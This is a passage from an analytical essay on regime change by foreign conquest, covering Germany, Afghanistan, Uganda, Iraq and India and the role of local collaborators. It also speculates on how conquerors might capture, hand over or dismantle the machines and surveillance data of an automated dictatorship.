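Germany is the best test of whether the conqueror's aims matter, because its two halves had the same Nazi past and broadly similar economies and political traditions. The western Allies let several parties compete for power. In the east, the Soviet Union pressured the Social Democrats into merging with the Communists in 1946, and the merged party ran a dictatorship. Soviet tanks put down a workers' uprising against it in June 1953. So an occupier that wants a dictatorship can impose one even where the conditions that Monten and Downes identify could have helped it build a democracy.

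Researchers disagree about why the western Allies succeeded in West Germany and Japan. Monten and Downes favour the explanation that both countries had industrial economies, fairly homogeneous populations and some experience of elected government. Germany had been a democracy from 1919 to 1933, and Japan had held parliamentary elections since 1890. James Dobbins and colleagues at RAND argue that the occupiers' time, manpower and money mattered most. The political scientist David Edelstein thinks fear of the Soviet Union made both peoples more willing to accept American troops and the Americans more willing to stay. All of these factors may have helped, and their effects are hard to separate because the two successes are so similar.

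Afghanistan is a difficult case for the idea that effort is enough, since the United States stayed for twenty years and spent enormous sums there. Dobbins could reply that it sent far fewer soldiers per inhabitant than it had kept in Germany. The Taliban's leaders also had a refuge in Pakistan, while Nazi leaders had none. Hamid Karzai, whom the Americans had helped install, fell out with them over air strikes and night raids that killed civilians, and in 2014 he sent the US government "my anger, my extreme anger". He left office peacefully that year, but in August 2021 his successor fled as the last American troops were leaving, and most of the Afghan army stopped fighting.

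Uganda had few of the conditions that helped Germany and Japan, and Tanzania was too poor to pay for a long occupation. The first president after Tanzania overthrew Idi Amin lasted 68 days. Milton Obote, whom Amin had overthrown in 1971, regained power in a disputed election in December 1980. Yoweri Museveni, an exile who had fought beside the Tanzanians, then started a guerrilla war in which probably more than 100,000 people died. He took Kampala in January 1986, and forty years later he was still president and Ugandans could not vote him out.

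Iraq is harder to classify. After the invasion, fighting between Sunni and Shia Arabs killed tens of thousands of people, and former officers of Saddam's army helped lead Islamic State, which seized a third of the country in 2014. In 2012, the Belfer Center's brief judged Iraq barely more democratic than it had been under Saddam. That seems harsh, because Iraq has since replaced its prime minister peacefully several times. But militias, some with close ties to Iran, still have power that voters cannot take away.

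In four of the five countries, the defeated regime never returned to power. Conquest can therefore end a regime's rule even when it fails to bring democracy. This could greatly help people living under a dictatorship that might otherwise last for centuries, but only if the next regime is easier to remove.

### Why conquerors have needed local help

A regime imposed by foreign conquerors has often been easier to remove because they needed local people to help run the country. In the 1930s, Britain governed more than 300 million people in India with an elite civil service of little more than a thousand, many of them Indian. Indians also made up most of the police and army. When Indian sailors mutinied in February 1946, British leaders had one more reason to doubt that they could hold the country, and India became independent the next year.

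*Militarized state-building interventions and the survival of fragile states* argues that modern interveners have to install a proxy regime because they cannot govern the target country directly. Similarly, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that rulers have had a reason to educate their own citizens and grant them political rights because they needed those citizens' work, taxes and military service.

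If both arguments are right, a foreign army that captured an automated dictatorship and had enough loyal machines would have one less practical reason to share power with the people it had conquered. It would not need a local president to persuade officials to work, or elections to persuade people to obey. Neither work discusses this case, and no army has ever captured such a dictatorship.

South Lebanon is a small real example of machines replacing local helpers. Israel occupied the area from 1978 to 2000, relying on a militia of about 3,000 Lebanese and losing more than 900 soldiers. *An Automated Occupation in South Lebanon* (Hage Ali and Najem, 2025) describes how Israel used drones for some of the work the militia had done, after a ceasefire in November 2024. It used one drone to order a driver to roll down his tinted windows, and another to tell a woman to stop so that her bag could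 be inspected. It also used drones to destroy bulldozers clearing rubble, apparently to keep more than 100,000 residents from returning.

By November 2025, Israeli attacks had killed about 300 people since the ceasefire, more than 100 of them civilians. Israeli soldiers still held several hilltops inside Lebanon, and people in Israel operated the drones, so Hage Ali and Najem go too far in concluding that occupation has become automated. Keeping a border strip largely empty is also much easier than governing it. The drones did not collect taxes, run hospitals or settle disputes, so Israel showed only that machines can do some of an occupier's coercive work.

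### Keeping the machines, handing them over or taking them apart

The occupations of 1945 show that conquerors can reuse a defeated regime's instruments of control or dismantle them. The Soviet secret police reopened the Nazi concentration camps at Buchenwald and Sachsenhausen and held tens of thousands of people there, including Nazi officials and opponents of the new communist order. Thousands died of hunger and disease. In October 1945, the Americans ordered Japan's government to abolish the special police who had hunted down dissidents and to free political prisoners.

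A conqueror who kept the old regime's automated system might acquire years of data on who knew whom and who had criticised the government, along with machines that could act on that information. Foreign occupiers have usually needed informers and interpreters to learn such things.

To use any of this, the conqueror would need access to the system. When the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, they acquired identity and payroll systems that foreign donors had helped build. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* says these held fingerprints, iris scans, addresses and the names of relatives. A former commander said the Taliban detained him for 12 days and took his fingerprints to find out whether he had served in the military. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* reports that they found no match and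 that it was unclear how much of the data they could use. A dictator who expected an invasion could make his system harder to capture by encrypting the data or ordering the machines to destroy it.

A conqueror with full access might still not be secure. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, argues that people in China will remain inventive and unpredictable even under AI surveillance, especially when officials cause economic distress. Foreign occupiers who did not know the country might cause more distress. But an occupier whose machines kept working could survive many such surprises, just as an automated regime could survive many false alarms.

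An occupier that wanted to leave could hand the machines to a local ally. His position would be very different from Karzai's or Castillo Armas's, because a policy below 6 on the scale from 0 to 10 would no longer put him in danger. An automated Afghan army might have held Kabul in 2021. Nearly half of imposed rulers have lost power by force, but with automated armies they might become some of the safest rulers in the world.

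The patron would have to worry that its ally would no longer need foreign support either. Kabila could turn on Rwanda because he controlled the government it had given him. A careful patron would therefore keep a way to switch the machines off, and the ally would have to please it for as long as he ruled. If the patron were a democracy, its voters might eventually demand better treatment for the people of the occupied country, who would have no vote themselves.

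A conqueror that wanted to free the country would have to dismantle much of the system but keep some of it, because the same computers might control electricity, food deliveries and emergency services as well as the police. Shutting them all down could cause the kind of damage that Peic and Reiter link to civil war. Leaving them running would tempt whoever won the first election to use them for repression. The conqueror could delete the files on dissidents and give control of the remaining computers to several independent bodies, but it would have to trust its own engineers to find every hidden back door.

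Even in a rich country, democracy might be harder to build than it was in West Germany. Monten and Downes found that economic development helps new democracies survive. If it helps partly because governments in rich countries depend on educated workers and taxpayers, wealth produced by machines might not help in the same way.

Fewer people would also be able to run the country. The Allies dismissed many officials in 1945 but could reinstate some of them, and in Japan the occupation governed through the existing ministries. After thirty years of automation, few people under fifty would have worked in a police station or a tax office. The new government would have to train almost everyone, and it would depend on the old regime's machines until it had.
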